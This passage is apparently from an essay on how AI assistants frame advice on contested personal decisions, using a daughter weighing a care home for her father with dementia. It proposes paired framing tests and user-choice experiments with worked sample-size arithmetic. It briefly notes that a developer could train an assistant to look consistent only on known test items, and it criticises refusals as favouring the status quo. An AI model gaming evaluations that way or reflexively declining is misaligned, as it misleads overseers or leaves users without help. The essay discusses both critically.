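Every sentence in the answer could be true or sincere, but the answer frames the number in only one way, presents one option as normal and offers a draft only for that option. It also never mentions what her father wants.

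Under the rules, the assistant would first suggest that she note her own leaning, then ask what her father and brother think. Suppose she replies that her father wants to stay and her brother opposes a move. The assistant could then answer:

| Rewritten answer | What changed |
|---|---|
| "With early dementia, your father may still be able to make this decision himself. His doctor can help you find out." | The first version assumed that the decision was hers |
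| "About 30 in 100 people like him who live at home have a serious fall within a year, and about 70 don't. I have no matching figure for care homes, where people also fall." | Both frames, and a warning that half of the comparison is missing |
| "You could change nothing, bring in a daily carer, try a month in a care home, or move him permanently. I've listed these by how much would change for him, not by merit." | No change and two compromises are on the list, with a reason for the order |
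| "Changing nothing keeps his routine but leaves him alone at night. A carer lets him stay but can't always be there. A trial month shows how he copes but may confuse him. A permanent move puts help nearby but is hard to reverse." | Each option has one advantage and one drawback, including the compromises |
| "I would try the carer first, because I give his wish to stay more weight than round-the-clock help. If a bad fall seems worse to you than an unwanted move, the trial month makes more sense." | The recommendation comes after the options, names its values and explains who should reject it |
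| "Your brother may see something that neither of us has considered. I'd ask him before deciding, and tell him how much you're doing now." | It credits her work without assuming that her brother is wrong |
| "I've left out costs and local services, which could change this advice. I can draft a message to a carer, a care home or your brother." | It names specific gaps and makes no single draft the default |

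The new answer is more than four times as long as the old one and is still slanted in some ways. Two of the four options are compromises, and the assistant recommends one that it added itself. The answer lists the existing arrangement first. It gives the case for a permanent move one short sentence, so someone whose parent had lain injured on the floor overnight might reasonably call it complacent.

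Another assistant could follow all seven rules, give safety more weight and recommend the trial month. The rules exclude the ordinary answer but leave a range of acceptable ones. Only testing an assistant on many questions can show whether its answers always fall on the same side of that range.

### Counting reversals

Developers already test whether models follow their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) addresses the same problem for developers' specifications more generally. Compliance tests can't reveal a slant that no rule mentions, but a paired test can.

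Testers can give an assistant two versions of the same dilemma. The second version could swap the order of the options, give survival rates instead of death rates, or replace "Should I move him?" with "Should I keep him at home?" Raters who don't know which version led to each answer then label it as favoring one option, the other or neither. A reversal is a pair of answers that favor different options.

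Testing the assistant with both the daughter's and her brother's accounts of their dispute is also useful. Its answers may differ, because each account includes facts that the other leaves out. A fair standard would be that the assistant doesn't tell both siblings they are right.

A raw count of reversals can mislead, because assistants often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose an assistant recommends the care home in 80% of conversations under one wording and 50% under the other, and the rest of the time recommends staying at home. The chance that two conversations disagree is then:

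- **First wording twice:** 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%
- **Second wording twice:** 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%
- **One of each:** (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 50%

With the wording unchanged, two conversations give different recommendations 41% of the time on average. Changing the wording raises this by only 9 percentage points, even though it changes the recommendation rate by 30 points. If the two versions' recommendation rates are p and q, the extra reversals equal (p − q)², which here is 0.3², or 0.09. Reporting "50% reversals" would therefore exaggerate the effect of the wording, while subtracting the 41% would understate it. Testers can measure the effect better by asking each version perhaps 20 times and comparing the two recommendation rates directly. The raw reversal rate is still worth reporting because it shows how much a user's advice depends on chance.

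The direction of the reversals also matters. Suppose the advice reverses in 50 of 200 dilemmas when the tester replaces "Should I do it?" with "Should I refrain?" If the assistant answered "no" to both questions in 40 of the 50 and "yes" to both in the other 10, it probably tends to answer "no". An even split would look more like random instability, which retraining would have to address differently.

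An assistant can pass this test by never recommending anything, so the tester should also record which options each answer lists and how much space each option gets. Keeping some dilemmas secret also helps, because a developer could otherwise train the assistant to be consistent only on the test.

### Comparing users' choices

Counting reversals shows what the assistant does, but not whether users are influenced. For that, researchers can randomly assign people to two versions of an answer and compare what they choose. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

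n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose the care home in each group. The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance sets z₁ at 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) sets z₂ at 0.84. Near an even split, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for each group. For a difference of 5 percentage points:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 7.85 × 200 = 1,570

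With 1,570 people per group, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is about 1.8 percentage points, so a true gap of 5 points is 2.8 standard errors. A measured gap counts as significant if it reaches 1.96 standard errors. The true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so 80% of experiments would find a significant difference.

The required number rises quickly as the effect shrinks, reaching about 6,280 people per group for a 2.5-point difference. It is lower when most people agree. If the shares were 10% and 15%, about 680 people per group would be enough.

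Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a measured gap of 1 point could reflect a true gap of up to 4.5. To show that two versions are within 5 points of each other, a developer would need a different test and about 1,710 people per group, assuming no true difference and the same 80% power.

The rewritten care-home answer mentions options that the ordinary one doesn't, so it ought to change some choices, and a difference in choices is not by itself evidence of manipulation. The simplest experiment would change only the order of the options or which half of the fall statistic comes first. To evaluate the whole rewrite, researchers could check which answer led to choices that better fit the values people had stated beforehand, as with decision aids.

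Researchers could cover more than one dilemma by giving each person several, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so ten answers from each of 157 people provide less information than one answer from each of 1,570. A company with a billion users could easily find enough people, but getting their consent and learning what they decided after closing the chat would be harder.

### Recommend, present views, question or decline

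Developers also have to decide whether the assistant should make recommendations. A user who asks "What would you do?" is asking for one. If the assistant gives it openly, she can see which side it takes and argue with it, whereas a preference hidden in the choice of facts is harder to spot. Even the 2025 Model Spec, which generally told the assistant not to take a stance on moral questions, warned against false neutrality when an issue has no real moral ambiguity.

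The main argument against recommending an option is that people may follow advice without using the reasons for it, as they did in the footbridge experiments. This problem gets worse as more people use the same assistant. Helming and Marsh warn that people who get similar answers from a chatbot may mistake its influence for independent agreement. If the daughter and her brother consulted the same assistant, its advice should count as one opinion in their argument rather than two.

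Another question is who gave the developer this role. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to an assistant that gives millions of families the same answer about care homes.

Presenting several views reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose which views to include. Neutral chatbots also changed people's opinions in experiments on political topics. A user who has spent months thinking about both sides may get nothing from reading them again.

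Questions can frame a decision too, even though asking them seems more respectful and can uncover facts that the assistant needs. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user who is no longer sure about a partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply leaves the choice to the user and asks when things started to change and what felt different. Even without giving advice, these questions direct the user's attention to what went wrong in the relationship. Asking what the user would miss most would instead direct it to what is good about the relationship.

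The reply also begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", which is itself a moral position. It is sensible for a breakup, but it would be a poor start to an answer about the father, because he may have the strongest claim to decide.

Declining to answer is the easiest rule to follow, and it prevents the assistant from giving bad advice. But in the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo. In the daughter's case, refusing does favor the status quo, since her father stays where he is until somebody acts. Declining also does the most harm to people who have no one else to ask.

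How the assistant should respond probably depends on the question. When nearly everyone would agree, it should recommend plainly. When the answer depends on facts that only the user has, it should ask for them first. On a contested question such as the care home, it makes sense to describe the options and then offer a recommendation if she wants one, so that she considers the alternatives first. This order might also reduce the recommendation's influence, but that is a guess.

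None of the experiments described here compared the four approaches directly. A trial could randomly assign people who face a real decision to an assistant that recommends, one that presents views, one that only asks questions or one that declines. Four groups allow six comparisons, so researchers would need a stricter significance threshold to limit false positives. With a standard correction, detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups would take about 2,420 people per group, or nearly 9,700 in total.

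A difference in choices wouldn't show which approach was best. Researchers could also ask participants to state the strongest reason against their decision, and ask them months later whether they still endorse the decision. For decisions like the daughter's, they should ask the father and the brother the same questions.
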